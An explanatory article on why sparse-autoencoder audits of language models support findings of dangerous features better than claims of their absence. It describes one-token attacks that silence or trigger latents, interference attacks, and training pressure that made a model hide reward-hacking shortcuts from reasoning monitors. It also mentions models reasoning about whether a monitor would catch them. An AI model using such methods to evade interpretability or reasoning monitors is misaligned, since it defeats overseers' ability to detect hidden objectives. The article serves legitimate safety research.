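# Presence and absence claims in sparse-autoencoder audits of language models

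## What a sparse-autoencoder audit reports

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. Each part is a latent, a unit that stays at zero on most text and rises above zero, or fires, on a particular kind of text. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a latent in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Others fire on bugs in code, flattery and talk of secrecy.

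Safety researchers took up sparse autoencoders because a model's own words are weak evidence about its aims. A model with a hidden objective, a goal it pursues but does not admit to when asked, will give reassuring answers. In an alignment audit, an investigation into whether a model has undesired objectives or behaviours, the auditor can instead run the model on chosen text and see which latents fire. The auditor makes a presence claim by reporting that they found a feature of concern in the model, such as one for deception. The auditor makes an absence claim by reporting that no such feature fired and offering this as evidence that the model lacks the property. The two claims need very different amounts of support.

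### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. This list is a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number. SAEs often read the residual stream, which is the running sum of the outputs of all earlier layers.

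Early work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, found that some neurons respond to more than one concept. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation for why individual neurons are hard to interpret combines two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents each feature, meaning a concept in the model's own representation, as a direction in activation space. The superposition hypothesis adds that a model can represent more features than it has neurons, because a space of many dimensions has room for far more almost perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. Features then interfere with each other somewhat, but this seldom matters because features are sparse, meaning that any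 one passage involves only a few of them. Each neuron takes part in many features, so examining neurons one at a time does not separate the features.

Researchers now dispute this picture. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers are as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE latents. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata goes further and argues, as a working hypothesis, that superposition was the wrong explanation for the image network on which the field built much of its early case. If these critics are right, auditors may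 come to read neurons directly, but an auditor who reports that no worrying neuron fired would still have to show that what they were looking for is absent from the model.

### Encoding and decoding

Write h for the activation vector at one layer and token. The SAE first encodes it and then tries to rebuild it:

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The matrix W_enc has one row per latent. Multiplying a row by h gives a score for how well the activation matches what that latent detects, and b_enc shifts the score up or down. The function φ then sets most of the scores to zero. The result, z, is a list with one value per latent and many more entries than h. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the model's activation space that corresponds to one latent. The decoder multiplies the column of each latent that fired by that latent's value, then adds up the results and a constant b_dec.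 The full set of latents is the SAE's dictionary.

Training pushes ĥ towards h, and most designs add a penalty for using many latents at once, because using more latents improves the reconstruction but makes it harder to read. The training objective doesn't specify which concepts the latents should represent, so a dictionary contains a latent for deception only if such a latent helped reconstruct h on the training text.

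*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes the common choices of φ. ReLU keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero. JumpReLU gives each latent its own positive threshold θ, keeps scores above θ unchanged and sets those below it to zero. TopK keeps the K highest scores for each token and discards the rest, which fixes the number of candidates directly and makes the sparsity penalty unnecessary.

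The choice of activation function affects what it means for a latent to be off. Under ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent is off when its own score falls short of a fixed threshold. Under TopK, it may be off because other latents scored higher. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* that a latent can be off for this reason while the evidence for its concept is still present. Whatever the activation function, a latent that just missed its cutoff has the same value, zero, as one whose concept left no trace.

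Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. An auditor reading the latents does not see the rest, which is up to 35% of the variance.

### Labels and searches

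A newly trained latent has only an index number, and because there are millions of latents, another language model names them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open pipeline for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent fired. They then showed an explainer model 40 short excerpts per latent, with the firing tokens marked, and the explainer wrote a short description, called the label. To grade the label, they gave it to a scorer model with a mix of excerpts on which the latent did and did not fire, and asked the scorer to identify the ones on which it fired. They estimated that writing labels for a million latents costs $200.

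The labels are usable but often slightly inaccurate. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer shown only the strongest activations tends to write a label that is too narrow, while one shown activations of every strength may write a label too broad to be informative. Some latents have no simple pattern in the text that activates them. One latent they studied made the model produce words related to reputation, and was easier to describe by that effect than by the text that activated it.

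Labels also have a limitation that better sampling of the excerpts would not fix. The explainer works from text on which the latent fires, and Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) observe in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that such examples show what a latent does, not what it fails to do. A latent could get the label "harmful requests" whether it fires on every harmful request or only on an arbitrary subset of them.

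Labels make a dictionary searchable. Templeton and colleagues mostly searched with targeted prompts: they ran text about a concept, listed the latents that fired most strongly and read their labels. The strongest latents often respond to punctuation or particular words, so they also ran sets of prompts, kept the latents that fired on all of them and dropped any that also fired on contrasting prompts. In one search they asked Claude 3 Sonnet about itself and filtered out latents that also fired on similar questions about the weather. This left latents for robots, destructive AI, consciousness, entrapment and ghosts.

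An auditor can use the same comparison to look for a flaw. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a follow-up experiment on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests). The researchers used ready-made SAEs for the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to compare the latents most active on evaluations with those most active on ordinary control text.

### What a presence claim needs

Suppose a search of this kind turns up a latent with the label "deception". To get from there to a statement about the model, the auditor has to establish four things:

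1. The latent fired on this input.
2. The label is right, so the firing marks the concept and not something that merely tends to accompany it.
3. The model uses the feature in producing its output.
4. The model has the property: it deceives, or it pursues the hidden objective.

An audit measures directly whether a latent fired, but the latent's label is less certain, partly because the search covers so many latents. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that among thousands of candidates, many will seem to correlate with any given target by chance. To find out whether the model uses the feature, researchers force the latent up or down and observe what happens to the output.

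Templeton and colleagues give a small example in which all four links hold. They told Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and it replied that it had, which its architecture makes impossible. Just before the reply, a latent for inner conflict fired. When the researchers set that latent to twice its maximum value, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget things. This is an easy case, though, because anyone who knew how the model worked could tell without an SAE that the reply was untrue.

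The step from a model's use of a feature to a property of the model is usually much harder. A model trained on many stories of betrayal will have features for betrayal whether or not it betrays anyone, and Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and lying are different. A latent for dangerous AI might fire while a model explains that its developers trained it to be harmless. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* treats latents that seem related to sandbagging as weak evidence, which ablation (switching the latent off) or steering could strengthen. Its example of a possible false positive is a refusal latent that was prominent on evaluations but not on the control text.

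A presence claim can fail at several points, but one good case is enough to establish it. The auditor can choose the input, the layer and the latent, and if all four links hold there, finding nothing elsewhere does not refute the claim.

### What an absence claim needs

Here the observation is a list of zeros. Let X be the inputs the auditor tried, L the layers that have an SAE, and S the latents whose labels looked worrying. The auditor saw that

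z_i(x, ℓ) = 0 for every input x in X, layer ℓ in L and latent i in S.

The conclusion that the model lacks the property goes well beyond X, L and S. It holds only if the feature would also be inactive at every other layer and on every other input that might bring it out, including situations the auditor never thought to try. Templeton and colleagues covered only the middle layer of their model, and they believe that many features in large models are spread across several layers, so that an SAE on any one layer captures only part of such a feature.

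A dictionary can also lack latents for concepts the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. The researchers estimated that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with roughly a billion working latents. One model's secret goal is likely to be rare in ordinary text, so it is unlikely to have its own latent. Even if it has one, the latent may be mislabeled, and an auditor watching other latents could miss it when it fires.

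Finally, the model may represent the concept without any single latent tracking it. Templeton and colleagues give a harmless example: latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, without any latent for the city itself. An auditor with a list of worrying labels would have no reason to examine either latent.

The available measurements also support presence claims better than absence claims. Templeton and colleagues tested whether four latents fired on the right things by having a model grade roughly 1,000 firings of each, and the strong firings all fitted the label well. This kind of test can support a presence claim, but an absence claim depends on sensitivity, the probability that the latent fires when the property is present. The team had more trouble measuring this. Their basic check was that the Golden Gate Bridge latent still fired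 on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages.

### Nanda's argument

In his 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that interpretability might well demonstrate misalignment, but that failure to do so "tells us little". He was arguing against a view he had once accepted, that looking inside an AI is the way to highly reliable safeguards because a deceptive AI can say whatever its overseers want to hear, but faking its internal processes is much harder.

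Nanda replies that examining a model's internals has deep problems of its own, even if models never try to hide anything. SAEs reconstruct activations with error and miss things, and researchers have no ground truth to measure their progress against. Models seem to contain some clean structure and a long tail of messy heuristics. Nanda guesses that deception belongs to the clean part, but he cannot be sure. To prove that something is absent, researchers would need to know how much of the model they have to understand, whether 90% or 99.99%, and how to rule out having missed the relevant part. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that current tools cannot read them.

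He also argues that tests of a model's outputs fail when the model can tell it is being tested. He expects neither these tests nor interpretability to be highly reliable for superintelligent systems, for which he tentatively suggests a standard of 99.9%, though he adds that a new research paradigm or automated research could change this forecast. He recommends using interpretability as one layer among several, which is valuable as long as its errors differ from those of the other layers. A commenter on the essay questions the more hopeful half of the argument and doubts that non-behavioural evidence could convince other people that an AI is deceptive.

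A complete account of a model's mechanisms would be the natural basis for an absence claim, but the teams that hoped to build one have changed course. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their group had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic to work that can help safety within about 18 months, including monitors that read activations directly. Meanwhile, researchers have made progress on presence claims, using newer tools as well as SAEs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate activations into ordinary sentences. Using this method in a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases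 in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they corroborated their audit findings with independent methods.

### Where adversarial fragility comes in

Everything so far assumes that nobody is trying to fool the model or the SAE. Adversarial fragility is the tendency of latents to switch on or off under small input changes chosen for that purpose. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that changing a single token was often enough to switch latents on or off, with little effect on the model's own activations.

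Firings and silences can both be manipulated, but this arguably weakens absence claims more than presence claims. An auditor can investigate a suspicious firing by rewording the input, ablating or steering the latent, and comparing the model's behaviour with the label. A silence gives the auditor no such starting point, because the latent reads zero whether it has been suppressed or the concept is absent.

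Whether that argument holds depends on how easily an input change can silence a latent, and on whether auditors can check a firing with a method that doesn't share the SAE's weakness. If silencing were rare and difficult, a wide search that found nothing would still be considerable evidence of absence. If every check used the same dictionary, false firings would undermine presence claims too, and much of the asymmetry would disappear.

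## How a small input change silences or triggers a latent

Li and colleagues measured how often changing one token silences or triggers a latent. They tested Google's Gemma2-2B and Gemma2-9B with JumpReLU SAEs, and Meta's Llama3-8B with a TopK SAE. The SAEs had between 16,000 and 131,000 latents each. Silencing a latent was easier than triggering one, partly because of how the researchers chose the latents.

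### The one-token test

The researchers paired unrelated texts, each 5 to 30 tokens long, from four datasets: harmful requests with harmless ones, business headlines with sports headlines, positive film reviews with negative ones, and sentences about art with sentences about science. For each combination of model, SAE and dataset, they kept 200 pairs that shared few active latents. They appended the words "The previous sentence is about" to each text and read the latents at the last token, where the model's activations should reflect what the text is about.

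An attack could replace one token of the text or add one at the end. The team searched each position separately and averaged the results, so an attacker who could choose the best position would do at least as well as the average.

To measure the effect on the dictionary as a whole, they compared the most active latents of two texts:

overlap(z, z′) = |I_k(z) ∩ I_k(z′)| / k

Here I_k(z) is the set of the k most active latents in z. An overlap of 1 means that the two texts have the same k most active latents, and an overlap of 0 means that the two sets share none. For a single latent, the attack succeeded if the latent went from zero to a positive value, or the reverse.

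Both measures change in jumps, which gives a search little guidance, so the team's search optimises the scores the encoder computes before φ sets most of them to zero. To change the whole set of active latents, it moves the full list of scores away from those of the original text or towards those of the other text in the pair. To switch one latent on or off, it raises or lowers that latent's score relative to all the others.

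### What one token changed

A one-token change cut the overlap with the original text's latents to roughly 20–30%. Searching for changes that matched the unrelated second text nearly doubled the overlap with that text's latents. The attacks on single latents flipped over 60% of those the team had selected, and about 90% when the aim was to switch a latent off.

In one set of trials, Li and colleagues tried to switch on the latents with the lowest values on the original text, and these attacks consistently failed. They think that most of these latents were dead, meaning that no input activates them. In another set, they chose latents that fired strongly on the second text, so each one could fire, and the attacks worked better. A fair comparison of silencing with triggering would leave out dead latents.

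The latents might change because the new token changed what the model represents. To check this, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations directly, to detect one concept per dataset, such as whether a request is harmful. Each probe was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. On 600 altered texts per probe, the share of texts in which the probe missed the concept rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and it did not rise in four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset.

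This is good evidence that the general topic survived in the activations. But the probes tested for one broad concept per dataset, while the silenced latents may have tracked narrower ones. Some of those narrower concepts may really have disappeared with the replaced word, since one token is a fifth of a five-token headline. The attacks also targeted the SAE and not the probes, so the probes' low miss rates don't show that a probe would withstand an attack aimed at it.

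A smaller case study helps with the first gap. The researchers took latents with clear, consistent labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents, and found the sentences that activated them most strongly. Changing one token elsewhere in the sentence silenced the latent at the word where it had fired, even though that word was still there. The published examples cover only two latents. The researchers suspect that latents with a clear meaning are especially easy to silence because they respond selectively, while others are almost always on or almost always off.

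The team also tested unoptimised changes. They asked another language model for 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, this cut the overlap among the most active latents by about 30% but flipped none of the individual latents they were tracking. This offers only limited reassurance to an auditor who rewords prompts in good faith, because the tracked latents had the highest or lowest values on the original text, and a synonym is least likely to flip those. The fall in overlap suggests much more turnover among latents that fire weakly, which may well include a latent for a rare or half-expressed concept.

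### Thresholds and margins

A latent can switch off while the activations barely change. Its score is s = w·h + b, where w is the latent's row of the encoder matrix, h is the activation vector, and b is a bias term. If a change in the input moves h to h + Δ, the score changes by w·Δ, so only the part of Δ that lies along w affects this latent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that w has length 1 and the latent has a score of 4.0 and a JumpReLU threshold of 3.5. A shift of 0.5 in the direction opposite to w lowers the score to 3.5, which is no longer above the threshold, so the latent's value drops from 4.0 to 0. If the activation vector has length 100, the shift is only 0.5% of that length. An auditor who reads only the latent's value can't tell that the score fell by just an eighth.

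Suppose a linear probe is applied to the same activations. Its direction also has length 1, and its score is 3.0 above its cutoff. The same shift can lower that score by at most 0.5, and only if the probe has exactly the same direction as the latent, so the probe still fires with a margin of at least 2.5. Wider margins may explain why the probes in Li and colleagues' study held up, though the probes also detected broader concepts and were not under attack, which may have helped.

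For any detector that compares a weighted sum with a cutoff θ, the shortest shift that reaches the cutoff has length

d = |s − θ| / ‖w‖

so a detector is fragile when its margin is small compared with the length of its weight vector. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) applies similar reasoning to image classifiers. For a linear classifier on top of sparse features, it derives exact guarantees of how large a change to the image the classifier can tolerate. An auditor of a language model can't get such a guarantee from the formula for d alone. A new token passes through many nonlinear layers before it affects h, and a one-token edit may produce a tiny shift or a large one.

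A TopK latent can go silent even if its own score doesn't fall. Suppose K is 50 and the latent ranks 48th with a score of 4.0. If a new token raises three lower-ranked latents above 4.0, the latent drops to 51st, so its value is 0 even though its score is still 4.0.

The formula for d is the same in both directions. A latent with a score of 3.0 and a threshold of 3.5 needs a shift of 0.5 to switch on, as much as the latent at 4.0 needs to switch off. Triggering a silent latent that is able to fire is therefore as easy as silencing an active one when their scores are equally far from their thresholds. Most silent latents are probably farther away, because only a small fraction of the dictionary fires on any one token and many of the other latents have nothing to do with the text.

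An attacker can cause a false alarm by making any one latent on the auditor's list fire, and can choose the one closest to its threshold. To produce a false all-clear, the attacker has to silence every latent on the list that would otherwise have fired, at every token and layer the auditor reads. The 90% figure is for one latent at a time, so it overstates how often an attacker could silence a whole list. But the fall in overlap to 20–30% shows that one token can displace most of the leading latents together.

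The case for trusting presence claims more than absence claims has to depend on what an auditor can do after a latent fires, rather than on false firings being harder to produce than false silences.

### Interference between features

An attacker doesn't have to find text that bears on a latent's concept. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, start from the readout of a feature, meaning the value obtained by projecting the activation vector onto the feature's direction. If feature j has direction v_j, of length 1, and strength a_j, the readout is

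v_j·h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j·v_i)

The first term is the feature's own strength. The sum is interference from every other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to v_j. On ordinary text, few features are active at once, so the sum stays small.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explain how an attacker can get past the negative biases that networks learn, which work like thresholds and suppress small amounts of interference. These biases are enough when the interference adds up more or less at random, but an attacker can make many small contributions point the same way. Suppose 40 unrelated features each overlap with the target direction by 0.05, and an attacker raises each of them by 0.5. Together they add 40 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 1.0 to the readout, which lifts a latent from 2.8 to 3.8, over a threshold of 3.5. If the overlaps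 are −0.05 instead, the same increases lower a latent from 4.0 to 3.0 and silence it.

Both papers support this account with experiments on small artificial networks in which the researchers control the amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis trained networks to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Vulnerability to attack generally rose as the networks packed in more features per dimension, except for one dip where features formed opposite pairs. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced the packing. Stevinson and colleagues derived the best possible attack from the geometry and compared it with the attacks that a standard search found. The derived and found attacks pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). When the network had enough room to give every feature its own perpendicular direction, none of 1,000 attempted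 attacks succeeded.

The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output and measured how well interference predicted the pattern of successful attacks. On a dataset with ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when that layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Yet accuracy under attack was about 12% with two dimensions and 14% with ten, so the classifier remained almost as easy to fool. It evidently had other weaknesses that an attacker could use once the interference was gone. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for this kind of vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

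None of these experiments attacked the latents of a language model's SAE, and some researchers now doubt that superposition accurately describes real networks. But the SAE has its own interference problem, whether or not the model uses superposition. Gemma2-9B's activation vectors have 3,584 dimensions, and the largest dictionary that Li and colleagues used on it has 131,000 latents. That many directions can't all be perpendicular, so some latents must respond to shifts unrelated to their labels. The threshold normally keeps those responses at zero.

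### Running the model through an SAE

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs can make a model harder to attack, which seems to conflict with the preceding results. They inserted a ready-made SAE at a middle layer, so that later layers received the reconstruction ĥ instead of h. They then tried to jailbreak the model, or make it produce harmful output that its safety training should prevent. Across six models, the median success rate of one standard attack fell from 55.0% to 19.05%, and that of another from 19.35% to 9.7%.

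Saiyed and colleagues suggest that the SAE acts as a bottleneck that discards much of what the attacks rely on. Their other measurements fit this idea. When they tried attacks tuned to the unmodified Gemma2-9B on the same model with an SAE inserted, only 0.9% worked when an average of 11 latents fired per token, compared with 21.2% when 310 did. The SAE's placement had an even larger effect. With the SAE at layer 5, 0.9% of attacks worked, compared with 51.4% at layer 35. However, with the early placement, the model gave harmful answers to 12.2% of harmful requests that contained no attack.

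The benefit was less clear for ready-made jailbreak prompts, which an attacker can use without access to the model's internals. Their average success rate fell from 23.2% to 16.0% according to one automatic grader, fell slightly but within the margin of error according to a second, and did not meaningfully change according to a third. Stevinson and colleagues had little success with a similar insertion in an image model. With an SAE at one of three earlier layers, the model recovered the right answer on only 1–2% of attacked images. With an SAE at the final layer, it recovered the right answer on 11%, but the SAE also caused it to misclassify 14% of the clean images it had previously classified correctly.

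Saiyed and colleagues describe their question as complementary to that of Li and colleagues. The jailbreak attacks try to change what the model does, while the one-token attacks try to change the latents an auditor reads. The two sets of results are compatible because a model could become harder to jailbreak while its latents remain just as easy to silence. In most audits, the auditor reads the SAE's latents but the model runs on its original activations, including everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Jailbreak resistance in a model that runs on the reconstruction therefore doesn't make a latent's silence more informative in an ordinary audit.

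### Who makes the change in an audit?

In an alignment audit the auditor usually writes the prompts, so it isn't obvious who would insert the misleading token. Li and colleagues borrow a distinction between cooperative contexts, where the people who provide an explanation and the people who use it have similar aims, and adversarial contexts, where their aims conflict. Their attacks belong to the adversarial kind. The success rates measure how often a search with access to both the model and the SAE can flip a chosen latent, not how often a latent is wrongly silent on a prompt that an auditor wrote in good faith. The synonym test is closer to the auditor's situation, and latents can also stay silent for reasons that don't involve an adversary.

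Users become a threat when an auditor samples real conversations or a developer uses latents to monitor a deployed model. A user would need access to the model and its SAE, or to a similar enough pair. Li and colleagues found that texts tuned to disturb one model's active latents also disturbed another's, though less strongly. They tested this only for whole sets of latents, because single latents in different models do not correspond. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial networks, 5% to 98% of attacks transferred from one network to another, depending on how similarly the two networks arranged their features.

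Someone who supplies training data can't edit the auditor's prompts, but can influence how the model responds to all of them. For instance, they might tie an unwanted behaviour to wording so unusual that no ordinary prompt would trigger it. The auditor's latents would then be silent because the relevant computation never ran, and even a robust SAE wouldn't help. Silencing a particular latent through training data would be much harder if the auditor trains the SAE after the model is finished, because the supplier would have to predict which latents the SAE would learn.

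Training can also silence a latent without anyone intending it. If a developer penalises a model whenever a worrying latent fires, training can reduce the penalty either by removing the behaviour or by changing how the model represents it so that the latent stays below its threshold. In the second case, as with input attacks, a small shift in the activations is enough. An adversarial token works on one prompt, and the auditor may be able to undo its effect by rewording. But a change to the model's weights applies to every prompt, so rewording may not bring the latent back, though training a new SAE on the changed model might.

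Google has reported this kind of pressure acting on a different signal, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the written reasoning. During training, terms related to reward hacking (taking shortcuts that score well without doing the task as intended) became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

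Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26% over the same run, so the model had not simply become more honest in its work. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. This is the best evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

Someone who relied on the written reasoning to detect shortcuts would have caught about 89% of them at the start and about 64% at the end. An explicit admission would still have been strong evidence of a shortcut, but a transcript without one had become much weaker evidence that there was no shortcut. The same asymmetry exists between presence and absence claims, and here it arose without an attacker.

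The analogy with latents is imperfect because written reasoning is part of the model's output, which training adjusts directly. A latent stops firing only if the model's activations shift relative to the SAE's fixed encoder. The Google run shows that training pressure can suppress a warning sign without reducing the behaviour behind it, but it did not involve an SAE, so it doesn't show how quickly training would suppress a latent.

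Keeping a signal out of the reward may not be enough to protect it. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports experiments in simple artificial environments where researchers penalised models only for their final output. Models penalised for mentioning a form of cheating in that output also stopped mentioning it in their reasoning. Developers also sometimes include a signal in the reward by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of written reasoning to the reward function, affected three models and went unnoticed for a long time. Redwood warns that training against interpretability signals or written reasoning makes them substantially less useful for monitoring. An auditor who wants to rely on a silent latent therefore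 needs to know whether that latent, or anything closely related to it, influenced the model's training.

The model itself might also keep a latent silent through the text it writes. Each token of its reasoning becomes input for the next step, so an auditor who chooses the prompt does not choose all the text the model processes. OpenAI has published examples of models reasoning about hidden tests and about whether a monitor would catch them breaking an instruction. A model that reasons this way has some of the motive for evading an audit. To evade an SAE, it would also need the ability, from explicit knowledge or from training, to choose words that move its activations below a particular latent's threshold. The published examples contain no sign of that ability.

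## Why a latent can stay silent with no adversary

Latents also fail to fire on their concepts in ordinary text, when no attacker has chosen the words and no training pressure has acted on the model. An absence claim therefore starts from a sensitivity that is below 1 and often unmeasured. The dictionary may have no latent for the concept, other latents may fire in place of the one the auditor monitors, or the label may be wrong. Even a latent that works well can be missing from a second dictionary trained on the same model, or stop firing when the auditor adds one word to the prompt.

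### Concepts without a latent

Rare concepts are the most likely to lack a latent, and Templeton and colleagues measured how common a concept has to be to get one. They checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Elements that appear often in the training text almost always had a latent, while rare ones did not. In every category, a dictionary had a 50% chance of including a concept whose frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of working latents.

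The larger dictionaries had far fewer working latents than their sizes suggest. The team counted a latent as dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the dictionary of 1 million, 35% in the one of 4 million and 65% in the one of 34 million. The largest dictionary therefore had about 12 million working latents, only about 12 times as many as the smallest, though it was 32 times as large. Even in the largest, a concept had to be mentioned about once per 12 million tokens to have an even chance of getting its own latent. Famous people and large cities easily reach that frequency, but a goal peculiar to one model probably doesn't.

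These figures are from 2024, and the team expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead latents. Their search could also miss latents that existed. They ran a short prompt naming the concept, took the five strongest latents on the last token, had a model label them, and asked a person whether any label picked out the concept. A latent in sixth place would have counted as missing, so the true coverage may have been higher. Still, they thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. Finding them all, in every layer, would have taken much more computing power than training the model did.

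The SAE's training text matters too. Templeton and colleagues used text that contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. Many latents still worked in such conversations, which the team took as a good sign. But if a concept comes up only when the model is acting as an assistant, an SAE trained without such conversations has no examples to learn it from, and a hidden objective could easily be such a concept.

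A larger dictionary adds missing concepts, but it also splits concepts that a smaller one already covers. The smallest of the three dictionaries had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had eleven. Sometimes the general latent disappears. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. Similarly, an auditor looking for a deception latent might find only latents for fraud, flattery and bluffing, and see no response to a kind of deception that none of them covers.

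### Absorption

A general latent can also survive but fail to fire on some of the inputs it should cover, which researchers call absorption. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains it with concepts where one implies the other, as India implies Asia. The SAE tends to learn one latent for India and another for "Asia except India". Likewise, a latent for words that start with S may fire on most such words but miss some for no obvious reason.

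A latent can stay silent because training pushes the SAE to use few latents. Let the activation for the word "short" be s + e, where s is the direction for "starts with S" and e is everything else about the word. A dictionary with one latent for s and one for e needs both to reconstruct the activation. A single latent for "short" with s + e as its decoder column gives exactly the same reconstruction with one fewer active latent. Training therefore favours an S latent that stays at zero on "short". An auditor who reads that latent sees no activity, even though the model still represents the first letter and the reconstruction still contains it.

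Suppose other latents absorb 3 of every 10 cases, leaving the general latent with a sensitivity of 0.7. Absorption is systematic, so the general latent misses the same cases every time, and trying many inputs may not help an auditor. If misses were independent, with a 30% chance on each input, the chance of missing on all of five inputs would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. But if a deception latent skips fraud because a separate fraud latent covers it, an auditor could run the model through fifty fraud scenarios and see the deception latent at zero in all of them.

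Researchers can measure absorption for first letters because the right answers are easy to obtain. In the usual test, described in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders*, a researcher trains a linear probe to read the first letter from the activations and collects the words that the probe gets right but the main latent misses. If another latent fires on one of these words and points in nearly the same direction as the probe, that latent has absorbed the case. An auditor can't run this test for a hidden objective without labelled examples of the model pursuing it. The usual quality scores won't reveal absorption either, since they average over the whole dictionary. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) notes that a score of 0.99 is compatible with 5% of latents behaving incorrectly.

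*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) suggests that it would be difficult for the auditor to add the absorbing latents to the watch list. In the TopK SAEs it examined, each absorbing latent accounted for only about 1% of the tokens that the general latent missed. About half of the tokens on which an absorbing latent fired did not start with the letter, so its label might not mention the letter.

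Absorption does not explain every miss. The same paper examined Indonesian verbs with either of two common prefixes, in cases where a probe could read the first letter but the general latent did not fire. Absorption accounted for only 1 of 84 cases with one prefix and 6 of 243 with the other. The paper's explanation is that the model encodes the first letter of these verbs weakly. Such misses are worse for an auditor because no other latent has taken over the signal.

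The pressure to use few latents can also remove the narrow latents and keep the general one. *HiPACE* (2026) studies this for families such as fruit, with apple, banana and pear as members. Let k members of a family be active, let each differ from the family's shared direction by an amount α, and let the sparsity penalty be λ per active latent. A dictionary that represents every member separately pays a penalty of λk. One that uses only the shared direction pays λ, plus a reconstruction error of kα² for the differences it drops. The second option is cheaper when λ exceeds

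λ_c = α²k / (k − 1)

which is the boundary that *HiPACE* derives for an idealised model of how features occur. With three active members and α = 1, the narrow latents stop being worth their cost at a penalty of 1.5. With α = 0.5, they do so at 0.375. The more alike the members of a family are, the more easily the dictionary merges them. Lying to a user and lying to a developer may be very much alike in this sense. If they are, an auditor will find no latent for the second, only a general one that also fires on harmless fiction about liars.

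### Labels that do not match

A latent can also stay silent because its label is too broad. Templeton and colleagues warn that many latents may represent something more specific than their top examples reveal. Text that fits the label would then often fail to activate the latent, and they expect this problem to grow as concepts become more abstract. One of their latents fired on misspelled variable names in three programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid input, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. "Code error" seems a fair label, but the team had not shown that the latent covered all code errors, and suspected that many other latents represent other kinds.

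A latent gets its label from the text that activates it, and a "deception" latent probably activates on novels, news reports and accusations that describe deception. A lying model instead writes statements meant to sound sincere, so a latent that tracks descriptions of deception can have an accurate label and still stay silent while the model lies.

For a single latent, these causes of silence multiply:

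sensitivity = P(the latent exists) × P(it fires, if it exists) × P(its label puts it on the auditor's list, if it fires)

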